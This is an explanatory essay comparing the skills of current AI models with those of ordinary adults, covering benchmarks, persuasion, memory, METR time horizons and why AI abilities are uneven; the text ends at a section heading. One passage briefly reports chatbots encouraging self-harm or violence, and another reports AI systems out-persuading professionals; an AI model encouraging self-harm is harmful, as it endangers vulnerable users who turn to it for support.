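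Forrester's own standard has the opposite problem. It requires AGI to learn, collaborate and build its own tools, and Forrester judges that Astra barely passes on two of these. Astra's learning lasts for only one session, and Forrester calls collaboration "the thin leg". Forrester still concludes that AGI has reached a first stage, in which a system works effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. Many useful programs fit that description, but it requires little generality.

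People at Google DeepMind have been more cautious. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, reports that the Levels of AGI scheme, even in its 2025 update, rates AI as "emerging" and not yet "competent". Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He first wants AI to become more consistent and better at continual learning, memory and reasoning. This is close to the floor rule, because no amount of skill at mathematics would make up for these gaps.

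More recent claims are about superintelligence. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Two days later, Elon Musk wrote that undeniable superintelligence had arrived, as El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* reports. He didn't name a model. If the proof was his reason, he was judging AI by its best skill, a looser standard than any of the three rules.

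Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice. He was judging AI by one of its weakest skills, which is also partly physical. Hendrycks and colleagues leave physical skills out of their definition of AGI, so a system could meet it without being able to drive.

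## How current models compare with ordinary people, skill by skill

Elon Musk and Yann LeCun could disagree so completely about superintelligence because each judged AI by a single skill. A fairer comparison would test one model on many skills and compare each score with those of a representative sample of adults. But the available studies test different models, and most compare AI with doctors, scientists or programmers instead of ordinary people.

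A model that outperforms experts at a skill, such as doctors at diagnosing illness, also outperforms the average adult, but a model that does worse than experts may still be better than average. Comparisons with experts therefore can't show which of a model's skills are below average. Finding those requires testing it on tasks nearly everyone can do, such as clearing a table or remembering a month later how a colleague likes things done.

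| Skill | AI system | AI result | People compared | Human result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | Leading models by 2025 | Over 90% | Non-specialists | 35% | Closer to average adults |
| Helping someone see an upsetting situation differently | GPT-4 | Better than 85% of people | People giving the same help | – | Closer to average adults |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | OpenAI's o3, 2024 | 87.7% | Scientists with PhD-level training | 65% | Experts |
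| Diagnosing rare and difficult cases | Microsoft system, 2025 | 80–85.5% | 21 doctors, without search engines or colleagues | 20% | Experts |
| Persuasion | AI systems, 2026 | Nearly three times the effect on donations | Professional canvassers | – | Experts |
| Professional documents (GDPval) | Best model of 2025 | At least as good in just under half of tasks | Professionals with 14 years' experience on average | – | Experts |
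| Software tasks that take 16 hours | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | About 50% | Skilled contractors, mostly with the same tools | About 20% | Experts |
| Household tasks | Robots, 2026 | 12% | Nobody tested | 100%, assumed | Average adults, assumed |

Many of these results are old, and a recent paper may still rely on tests of older models. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) collects a long list of comparisons, but several of the human advantages it reports come from tests between 2023 and 2025, which are useful as history but no longer show where people are ahead. On GAIA, a set of questions that are simple for people but hard for AI, it reports 92% for people and 15% for AI, but the AI was GPT-4 with plugins, tested in 2023. On unfamiliar visual puzzles, it reports a 2025 AI score of less than 5%. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 62.7% on the newer ARC-AGI-3,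 even under the standard test. The paper also cites a 2024 test in which the best agents finished about 30% of their tasks at a simulated software company.

### Mathematics, science and general knowledge

Mathematics is the clearest case of current models far exceeding the average person. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, and that Epoch then declared the test saturated, meaning it could no longer separate the strongest models. No human sample is available for comparison, but a typical adult would presumably solve none of these problems, so Astra is above average.

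Google's Gemini Deep Think also reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, with 35 points out of 42. Margondai and colleagues trust this result more than most because an outside body certified it and the problems were new. The model read and answered the problems in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. A year earlier, experts had to translate the problems into formal notation for Google's systems, which then needed days of computing.

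Models usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. *Think Fast*, an earlier project, measured what they can do without this step. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, by the same group, roughly estimates that Astra would answer correctly about half the time on tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly everything in the test set. The UK's AI Security Institute arrived at a similar figure, 30 minutes, on mathematics alone. Few people can do half an hour's work on a problem without writing anything down, so this ability has no close human equivalent.

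The human score of 65% on GPQA, the science test in the table, is less certain than it looks. The experts' score rises to 74% if mistakes they later recognised are excluded. OpenAI's o3 had scored above both figures by the end of 2024.

MMLU, a broad multiple-choice quiz, is one of the few knowledge tests with separate scores for non-specialists and experts. Ethan Mollick gives these as 35% for non-specialists and about 90% for experts in their own field in One Useful Thing's *Superhuman?*, written when GPT-4 was among the best models. Models have since passed 90% across the whole test, which a single person is unlikely to do because it would take expertise in every subject. The exact score means little at this level, since reviewers found errors in 6.5% of the answer key and models may have seen some of the questions in training.

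Mollick also describes how GPT-4's well-known bar exam result changed with the human comparison group. OpenAI reported that the model had scored higher than 90% of people on the American bar exam. A later analysis put it at the 69th percentile of everyone who took the exam and the 48th percentile of those who passed. On the scale used for the jaggedness index, assuming a normal distribution, these results would be z-scores of 1.3, 0.5 and −0.05. Nearly everyone in all three groups had studied law, so the average adult would do much worse than any of these groups.

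### Professional work

The conditions of the medical test in the table favoured the AI system. The 304 cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which tends to publish unusual ones. The 21 doctors were generalists, and the researchers didn't let them use a search engine or ask a colleague, as they would at work. The researchers also had ties to Microsoft, which had built the system. Margondai and colleagues discount the result for these reasons. Even so, a system that beats doctors fourfold would also beat untrained adults under the same rules.

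OpenAI's GDPval tests work closer to what people do in their jobs. Professionals in 44 occupations wrote 1,320 tasks, each requiring something a client or manager could use. Other professionals judged the results without knowing whether a person or an AI had produced them. The best 2025 model matched or beat the human expert on just under half of the tasks. An average adult given one of these tasks at random would only occasionally produce something usable, so the model would probably outperform ordinary people by a wide margin.

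GDPval covers only part of what a worker does. Somebody had already written down each task and attached the necessary materials, and somebody would have to check the result before using it. Claims that AI does this work a hundred times faster and more cheaply are based only on the time and cost of running the model.

### Persuasion, emotional support and ideas

There is strong evidence that AI is far better than the average person at persuasion. In the GPT-4 era, Mollick reported that people were 87% more likely to come round to an AI's assigned view than to that of an average human opponent. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

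The evidence on emotional support is weaker, because the results Mollick collected come from early models and short written exchanges. GPT-4 was better than 85% of people at helping someone reappraise a difficult situation. In another study, 149 actors played patients who texted with one of 20 primary care doctors or with Google's medical model. Other doctors rated the model higher on 28 of 32 qualities and equal on the remaining four. The actors preferred it on 24 of 26 measures, including empathy.

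Models may have improved a lot since then, but these studies test only whether the replies seem understanding. A friend also has to notice that something is wrong before anyone asks for help, remember what happened last time and know when to say nothing. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) counts emotional intelligence among AI's serious gaps and cites cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or violence. An AI can give better advice than most people in a typical conversation and still do serious harm in a few others, which an average rating would hide.

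The evidence for creativity in Mollick's list is a contest in which outside judges preferred GPT-4's startup ideas to those of business students. Such ideas are hard to check, so judges may reward ones that merely sound good.

METR has since given models a harder creative task, designing new tests for AI systems. Its latest results were published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR's staff found none of the AI designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. In another task, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

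Both failures matter to a company that wants to automate AI research, but they are weak evidence of how models compare with the average person, because designing a useful AI test is specialist work that most adults would fail at too. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, but he thought a fuller picture would require much more work.

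### Memory that outlasts a conversation

Long-term memory is the skill in which current models are most likely to be far below ordinary people. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no points for it, and Forrester found that what GPT-6 Astra learns lasts for only one session. A user who corrects a model on Monday may have to repeat the correction on Tuesday.

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel wrote in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that he had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated them five out of ten at these tasks and admitted that they might start at a higher level than an average person. But he still hired people because, unlike the models, his editors got better as they learned what he liked and what held his audience.

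Suppose a model always scores five out of ten on an editing job, while a new human editor starts at three and improves by half a point a month. The editor matches the model after four months and reaches eight after ten. A test on the first day would favour the model, even though the editor would be better by the end of the year. Nearly all the comparisons in the table are tests on the first day.

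Models do learn within a session. Patel found that their suggestions for an essay became good after he had rewritten the first few paragraphs, but that they lost this sense of his style when the session ended. He doubts that saving written notes solves the problem, comparing it to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and leaving a note for the next, who has never played. Even in programming, where most of the relevant facts can be put into words, he saw Anthropic's Claude Code undo an improvement because its summary of earlier work had left out the reason for the change.

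The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that the difference might be one of degree. People probably learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and developers can train a model on the same kind of signal. In his view, AI is worse at this because it judges its own work less reliably and learns less from each example. He also thought fairly simple extra training would solve Patel's podcast problem, but that nobody had made this easy for customers to do. For most useful work in mid-2025, he thought other weaknesses limited AI more.

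Patel and Greenblatt agree that current models fall short and disagree mainly about how hard the shortfall is to remove. People learn much more than models do from each example. Margondai and colleagues report that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, while language models train on a thousand to ten thousand times as many. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since models can also write software in a dozen programming languages and answer questions about tax law, which no 13-year-old can do. But models trained on only as many words as a child hears rarely match those trained on far more.

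### Seeing, handling objects and using a computer

Physical work is the other skill at which AI is clearly worse than the average person. According to Stanford's AI Index for 2026, which Margondai and colleagues cite, robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. Margondai and colleagues assumed the table's human figure of 100%, rather than measuring it, because people do these tasks routinely. Some adults would fail at some of them, but surely not at 88%, as robots do. Most definitions of AGI leave out physical skills, so this gap matters more for how closely AI resembles a person than for whether it counts as AGI.

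Visual perception is harder to judge. Mineault and colleagues use a classification that lists it, along with face recognition and language, among the abilities AI has largely mastered. But Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) write in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* that AI still can't reliably perceive and act in cluttered, lifelike scenes. Both could be right, because naming what is in a photograph is a different skill from working out where things are and how they are connected. Toner's example of models that couldn't count how often two lines crossed involves the second skill. That example dates from 2025, though, and a comparison with the average person would need newer models and a human sample.

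AI models have quickly become better at using ordinary software. OSWorld 2.0 tests models on long computer tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, in a simulation that accounted for delays. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. OpenAI calls Astra the world's best model for using a computer.

The meaning of this score depends on whether it includes partial credit. If it counts only finished tasks, Astra completes nearly three out of four. If it includes partial credit, a model could get about the same score by doing 73% of the steps in every task and never finishing one. The difference would matter a great deal to an employer who wanted a completed tax return, which is what Patel's test for computer use requires. The AI would have to find a small business's receipts on several websites, email people for missing invoices,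 ask about doubtful expenses and submit the form, and the taxes would not be done if it missed only the last step.

Running a small business adds weeks of decisions to such chores. Vending-Bench, a simulation from early 2025, gave models a task meant to be simple, which was to keep a vending-machine business going. Every model tested had some runs in which it fell into a pattern of mistakes and never recovered, even if it did well in others. These breakdowns had no clear connection to how full the model's context window was. A high average profit can therefore hide the risk that a particular run will fail. People's businesses fail too, and the models tested are now several generations old. It is still an open question how a current model would compare with an ordinary adult running the same business for the same period.

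### Noticing mistakes and changing approach

Most people notice when a plan isn't working and try something else. Mineault and colleagues used a small programming job to test whether AI models do the same. They asked each of three late-2025 models (GPT-5.1-Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) ten times to build a web page for practising three chess endings, each winnable in one move.

The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code and produced boards with pieces the user could drag. But none could do the whole job reliably, usually because the chess positions were impossible. In one position, the player about to move had already put the opponent in check. The program already included a chess library that could have caught such errors. In separate sessions, the researchers repeatedly told Claude Code what was wrong, hoping it would change its approach, but it kept inventing positions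 by hand.

Mineault and colleagues blame poor metacognition, since the model didn't notice what it was bad at, and poor cognitive flexibility, since it kept using a method that had failed. They say a novice programmer might struggle with the moving pieces but would at least check that the positions worked. That seems likely, but they didn't test any novices. They expect developers to fix this particular failure and present it as an example of a type of mistake.

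The same paper looks at how often developers test for such abilities. Nearly all of the 37 different benchmarks in the launch documents for Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 tested middling abilities such as planning and logic. The clear exceptions were ARC-AGI-2, which requires flexibility, and a customer-service test that requires some understanding of the customer. GPT-5.2 sorted the benchmarks, so these results depend on one AI model's judgment, although the researchers repeated the sorting 50 times to see whether its answers were stable.

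Newer models may already be more flexible. When OpenAI launched Astra, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize praised both the number of new environments it could solve and how efficiently it learned to solve them. In those environments, the player quickly finds out whether a move has helped, whereas in the chess job the model had to decide for itself that it needed to check.

Overconfidence is a related weakness. In a 2024 study, language models that rated their confidence numerically mostly gave figures between 80% and 100%, whether or not they were right. People misjudge their own abilities too, so poor calibration doesn't by itself make a model worse than the average adult. A fair test would give both the same questions and compare how far their confidence was from their accuracy.

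### A profile of eight abilities

Prunty and colleagues have come closest to measuring a full profile on real systems. They began with 18 abilities that matter in ordinary jobs, such as working memory and planning, and wrote a scale from 0 to 5 for how much of each ability a task demands. Most adults would meet a demand of 1, and only a small minority would meet a demand of 5. The researchers treat these descriptions as a guide and don't claim the levels match fixed shares of the population.

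Two AI models then rated 19,535 questions from existing benchmarks on these scales. They disagreed so much about two of the abilities, attention and memory for future intentions, that the researchers dropped both. Many of the other 16 tended to appear in the same questions, so the researchers merged them into eight.

The next step was to work backwards from right and wrong answers to the abilities that would explain them. For each ability that a question needs, the margin m is the system's ability minus the question's demand. The margins combine into a score z:

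z = α − log[ (1/K) × Σ e^(−mₖ) ]

where K is the number of abilities the question needs and α is a constant shared by all the systems. The chance of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

This formula gives most weight to the weakest margin. For example, a question might have a demand of 2 for both factual knowledge and object permanence, which is knowing that things still exist, and where they are, when out of sight. A system with abilities of 5.59 and 0.29 would have margins of 3.59 and −1.71. If α is zero, the formula gives it a 26% chance of answering correctly. A simple average of the two margins would give it a 72% chance, because the extra knowledge would make up for the weak object permanence.

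The researchers tested six systems: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-nano and o4-mini. Averaged across all six, the results were:

| Ability | Estimated level | Correct answers on questions that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (factual knowledge) | 5.59 | 59.0% |
| Social cognition | 4.08 | 65.2% |
| Language | 4.02 | 58.8% |
| Information integration and control | 3.70 | 58.8% |
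| Episodic memory (particular events) | 3.23 | 56.0% |
| Action planning and simulation | 1.99 | 57.3% |
| Instrumental reasoning | 1.22 | 56.8% |
| Object permanence | 0.29 | 45.8% |

The six systems had similar strengths and weaknesses, and their scores varied more between abilities than between systems. The main exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 4.25 in planning, while the next best system scored 2.37. The low average for planning therefore partly reflects how many small or older models were in the study.

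The estimated ability levels differ far more than the raw results. Systems correctly answered 59.0% of the questions that need factual knowledge and 56.8% of those that need instrumental reasoning, but the estimates for the two abilities are more than four points apart. Almost every question needs several abilities, so the formula has to attribute each mistake to one of them. It has particular trouble separating the three weakest abilities. The method accurately recovered the patterns of strengths of simulated systems with known abilities, but the simulations used the same formula as the analysis, so they can't show that real tasks follow it.

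Social cognition is near the top of this profile, although Mineault and colleagues list social reasoning among the abilities AI lacks. The social cognition questions were mostly short stories about what a character believes or feels, and models may have learned the usual answers from similar stories. The episodic memory score is also limited, because such questions can test whether a system remembers something from earlier in a text but not whether it remembers what happened last week.

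No people took the test, so the profile can't show whether any of these abilities is above or below the human median. It does suggest which weaknesses would matter at work. The researchers also surveyed 410 employees in six kinds of job, who divided 100 points among the abilities they considered essential for each of their main activities. Planning, factual knowledge, working memory, language and knowing how to do things were important almost everywhere. Most of the systems were strong in factual knowledge and language but weak in planning.

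### How long a task models can finish reliably

METR's time horizon makes it possible to treat reliability, or how often someone does a job well, as a skill. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that contractors first attempt the tasks, and the average time of their successful attempts at each task is used as its length. METR then fits a curve to each model's results to estimate the task length at which the model would succeed 50% or 80% of the time.

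METR estimates that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has a time horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate and about 3 hours at 80%. These figures measure the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model can run, and models usually work several times faster than people. A 50% success rate can also combine tasks that a model always completes with tasks that it always fails. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent using it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

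The 16-hour figure is much less certain than the 3-hour one. METR has plenty of tasks that take people around three hours, but few that take 16 hours or more, and it warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The shortage of long tasks also made estimates for weaker models uncertain. METR's original estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. In November 2026 METR added tasks that take people far longer than its original ones.

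The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. If METR's contractors were unusually fast or slow, by about as much as individual people differ, every horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 16-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours. METR also ignores contractors' failed attempts when it sets a task's length, and counting them would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The rate of improvement, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

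The difficulty of a task for AI doesn't rise in steady proportion to its length either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

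Mineault and colleagues use METR's data to compare how success falls as tasks get longer. If an agent had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be about 0.3 times its 50% horizon. For models since GPT-4 the ratio is about 0.2, and for METR's contractors it is about 0.04. Their curves can be written as

chance of success = 0.5^[(t / t₅₀)^k]

where t is the length of the task, t₅₀ is the 50% horizon, and k is 1 for a constant risk, 0.68 for recent models and 0.36 for people.

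| Length of task | Constant risk | Recent models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 87% | 74% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 4% | 20% |

On very long tasks, people's success falls more slowly than models' does, which Mineault and colleagues attribute to people's ability to notice errors and recover from them. They note that the shape of the models' curve has hardly changed since GPT-4, even though the 50% horizon has grown from 4 minutes to 16 hours. They think newer models make fewer mistakes at each step but are no better at recovering from them.

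The contractors' success rate falls more gradually than Mythos's as tasks get longer, but that doesn't make them more reliable overall, because their 50% horizon was only about 90 minutes. Their 80% horizon would be about 4 minutes, compared with 3 hours for Mythos, and they succeeded on about 20% of 16-hour tasks. If one extends both curves far beyond the data, the contractors overtake Mythos only on tasks of around 230 hours, where both succeed less than 2% of the time. The human results also come from an earlier set of tasks, and the contractors were working quickly on unfamiliar projects. Somebody who knew the code would probably have done better.

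These contractors are much more skilled at this work than average adults. They are professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years' experience, and most went to a leading university. An ordinary person would fail nearly all the longer tasks, however slowly they worked. So Mythos is more reliable than the average person on this kind of work and, within the range METR can measure, apparently more reliable than the contractors too.

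The comparison may come out differently for other kinds of work. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check the results. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge their work as a whole, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude between fields. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google confirm this. The tasks AI can handle there are much shorter than METR's chart would suggest, and at OpenAI the 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasters had predicted. These figures are probably a better guide to what a company can hand over to AI today, but they don't show how AI compares with people. People also fail more often when the work is messy, so a fair comparison would have to give both the same messy tasks.

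## Why the skills are uneven and whether the gaps close

Developers can train a model most easily on tasks that a computer can check, like METR's. That may be much of the reason models do so well on them. Other explanations for AI's uneven skills involve evolution, the supply of training data, or the fact that models stop learning when training ends. These explanations lead to different predictions about which gaps will close.

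### Old skills and new ones

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make a computer play draughts or take an intelligence test as well as an adult, but "difficult or impossible" to give it a one-year-old's perception and mobility. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He thought the difference arose because evolution has had up to a billion years to improve seeing and moving, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. People are so good at seeing and moving that they don't notice how hard these skills are.

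*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024), written for Epoch AI, develops this idea. Erdil estimates that storing the strength of every connection in a brain would take about 100 terabytes, while the human genome holds less than a thousandth of a terabyte. Genes can therefore specify a brain's layout, some instincts and a way of learning, but each person has to learn the rest. By age 30, a brain has done no more computation than a leading AI model uses in training, and it has seen far less data. Erdil concludes that where people are still ahead, the brain must have a better way of learning.

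Evolution would have improved that way of learning most for skills that are both old and valuable for survival or reproduction. Communication is old, but being good at it gives an animal little advantage if the others in its species are bad at it.

Erdil uses this to predict the order in which AI will catch up. Where natural selection has strongly favoured a skill, nearly everyone is good at it, so people differ little. Metabolic efficiency doesn't vary tenfold between people, for example, whereas mathematicians' productivity can. AI should therefore catch up sooner in skills where the best people are far ahead of the median person with the same amount of training. In December 2024 he expected AI to automate the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, writing and composing relatively early, and car repair, plumbing and surgery later.

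Erdil's prediction looks right so far. Models now solve research-level mathematics problems, while robots still fail at most household tasks. But models were already improving quickly at mathematics and programming when he wrote, so his successes there are only weak evidence for his view.

*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as measuring the brightness of an image, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Suppose 25 tasks are easy for both, 25 are hard for both, 25 are easy only for people and 25 are easy only for computers. Knowing how hard a task is for people would then not help predict how hard it is for computers. But anyone who ignored the first two groups would find that the remaining tasks fit the paradox perfectly.

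The essay also points to object recognition, an evolutionarily old skill that people once cited as an example of the paradox. AI improved at it dramatically around 2012, using ideas that researchers had largely worked out in the 1980s, before Moravec's book appeared. This shows that AI can overcome its difficulty with an old skill within a few years, even after decades of struggling with it.

Erdil's point about variation also affects the jaggedness index, J, because J measures gaps in human standard deviations. Suppose adults clear a table without breaking anything 98% of the time, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. A robot that manages 90% has a z-score of −4. On a puzzle test where the standard deviation is 20 points, a model that is also eight points behind has a z-score of −0.4. Skills that nearly everyone has will therefore look like AI's largest weaknesses, even when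 a modest improvement would close the gap.

### Examples and automatic checks

Models learn from examples, so they should do best where examples are plentiful. Erdil thinks a large advantage in data can make up for a worse way of learning. This would explain why AI could write fluent English before it could tidy a kitchen. The internet has far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, but there is no comparable record of how people move their hands.

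If a model's skills depend mainly on its training data, it could succeed at one task and fail at another that people find just as easy. *A Bear Case*, a pessimistic set of predictions from March 2025, takes this idea furthest, describing models as competent at problems whose solutions appear in their training data and at very similar problems, but at little else.

More data might improve a model everywhere and still leave it just as uneven. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* compares the points a model has learned to the pylons of a bridge. The longer the span between two pylons, the more uncertain the model's answers are there. If spans of 2 metres and 8 metres alternate, the average span is 5 metres. But 80% of the bridge's length is in the long spans, so someone crossing it is, on average, on a span of 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres,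 which makes the whole crossing safer, but 80% of it is still on the long spans.

Whether the gap has narrowed depends on how one measures it. In this model the expected error on a span is a sixth of its length, so the long spans have four times the error of the short ones both before and after the improvement, but the difference between their errors falls from 1.0 to 0.5. J is based on differences, so a similar improvement could lower it even if the ratios between errors stayed the same.

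Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, adds to the unevenness because it works best where success is easy to check, as Toner pointed out. No program can reliably tell a good legal argument from a bad one, and *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* suggests that this difficulty, rather than evolution, may hold AI back in law.

ARC Prize's paper on its third set of puzzles, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), combines the two ideas. It says that current reasoning models can automate any field in which they have enough background knowledge and get exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. Because the programs that check answers are expensive to build, ARC Prize expects developers to start with the fields that will repay the investment. Morris and colleagues suggest that training a model against specific, checkable goals may make its skills more uneven, while more or different general training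 data may make them more even, but they leave this for others to test.

*A Bear Case* predicted that reinforcement learning would not generalise much beyond fields where answers are easy to check. The best models' results in research mathematics are no evidence against this, because mathematics is one of those fields. Persuasion is a better test, since no program can check whether an argument will change someone's mind. AI now outdoes professionals at persuasion, but developers can train on people's reactions, so the skill needn't have carried over from mathematics. METR's finding that AI couldn't design useful new tests fits the prediction.

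Four of the skills already discussed help to separate evolutionary age from data and checking:

| Skill | Old in evolutionary terms? | Many examples and easy checks? | AI result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | No | Yes | Far above the average person |
| Naming objects in photographs | Yes | Yes | Slightly better than a trained person by 2015 |
| Designing useful tests for AI | No | No | METR's staff found none of the designs useful |
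| Household tasks | Yes | No | Robots succeed at 12% |

AI is good at mathematics and naming objects, as we would expect if data and checking decided which skills it learns well. If the age of a skill were decisive, AI would be good at mathematics and test design and bad at the other two. Four hand-picked skills can't settle the question, and the third row compares AI with specialists. But they suggest that AI can catch up in an old skill once developers have enough examples and an easy way to score attempts. For housework, developers would need to record or simulate a very large number of kitchens.

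### Weights that stop changing

A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers normally stop changing the weights before releasing the model. The model can use anything in its context window during a conversation, but this doesn't change the weights, so the next conversation starts from the same point. That is why a model could pick up Dwarkesh Patel's style while helping with an essay and lose it when the session ended.

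If this explanation is right, models should do well when everything they need fits in the context window and badly when a skill takes months to build up. They should also improve when given better ways to carry information forward, even if their weights stay the same.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) tests the second prediction on the games of ARC-AGI-3. The official harness discarded the private reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised older material. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

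Much of the apparent inability to learn was therefore memory loss during a game. But people can finish one of these games in about 20 minutes, so the experiment tests only learning within a single session. A test of lasting learning would give a model months of work in one office and measure whether it kept improving. If a model with fixed weights and good notes improved as much as a new employee, fixed weights would no longer explain much of the gap between models and people.

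### The general factor

All four of these causes make AI's skills more uneven. But scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, so something may also be improving the skills as a group.

Researchers study this in much the same way as psychologists study people's intelligence tests, with models as the test-takers. They put every test on the same scale and look for the single weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation as possible. This sum is the general factor. If K tests all correlate with one another at r, it explains this share of the variance:

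share = [1 + (K − 1) × r] / K

If every pair of five tests has a correlation of 0.5, a general factor explains 60% of the variance in scores, and if the correlation is 0.875, it explains 90%. In people, the general factor typically explains 40% to 60%.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for such a factor in 12 tests. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) did the same with tasks in Danish, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) with ten popular benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, used five tests of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers a wider range, including computer use, video and games.

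| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variance explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% |
| *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* | Not given here | 8 | 75% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About 50% |

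Some of this is due to progress over time. Newer models do better than older ones on nearly every test, which makes any two tests correlate. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the share fell from 90% to 77%. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks and also warns that some of it is due to progress over time. The number of factors also depends on the tests. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), an earlier analysis by Burnell and colleagues found three correlated factors, for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning.

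Epoch AI describes two worlds in which models' scores on different skills would rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything, and weak skills would catch up with little extra work. In a "contingent" world, scores rise together only because developers work on all the skills at once, and each weak skill would need its own work to catch up.

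The evidence for the contingent world comes from a second, smaller factor. Models that score high on it are good at operating computers and doing office tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness" because the top five models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and this apparently didn't make its models exceptional at mathematics. But the factor is only borderline significant, and Epoch AI treats it as weak evidence. A better test would be a benchmark for an unusual skill that no developer had trained for, but outsiders don't know what the training data contained.

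Krakauer argues that the general factor is weakening. Among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, it explained 92% of the variance on four tests. Among four models released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024, it explained 64%. We would expect this drop if reinforcement learning had improved some skills much more than others. But four models are too few to establish that the factor is weakening, as Krakauer acknowledges. The newer models also scored close to the maximum on some of the tests, so correlations involving those tests reflect mostly noise.

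Krakauer also finds that seven of the ten pairs of tests correlate negatively once he subtracts the general factor. This is less informative than it seems, because when five tests contribute about equally to a factor, subtracting it forces what remains to add up to roughly zero. The average correlation then has to be about −0.25, and his is −0.24. But the subtraction doesn't determine which pairs stay positive. Competition mathematics still correlates positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming, so there may be two families of skills beneath the general factor.

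### Why a shared factor doesn't make a model human-like

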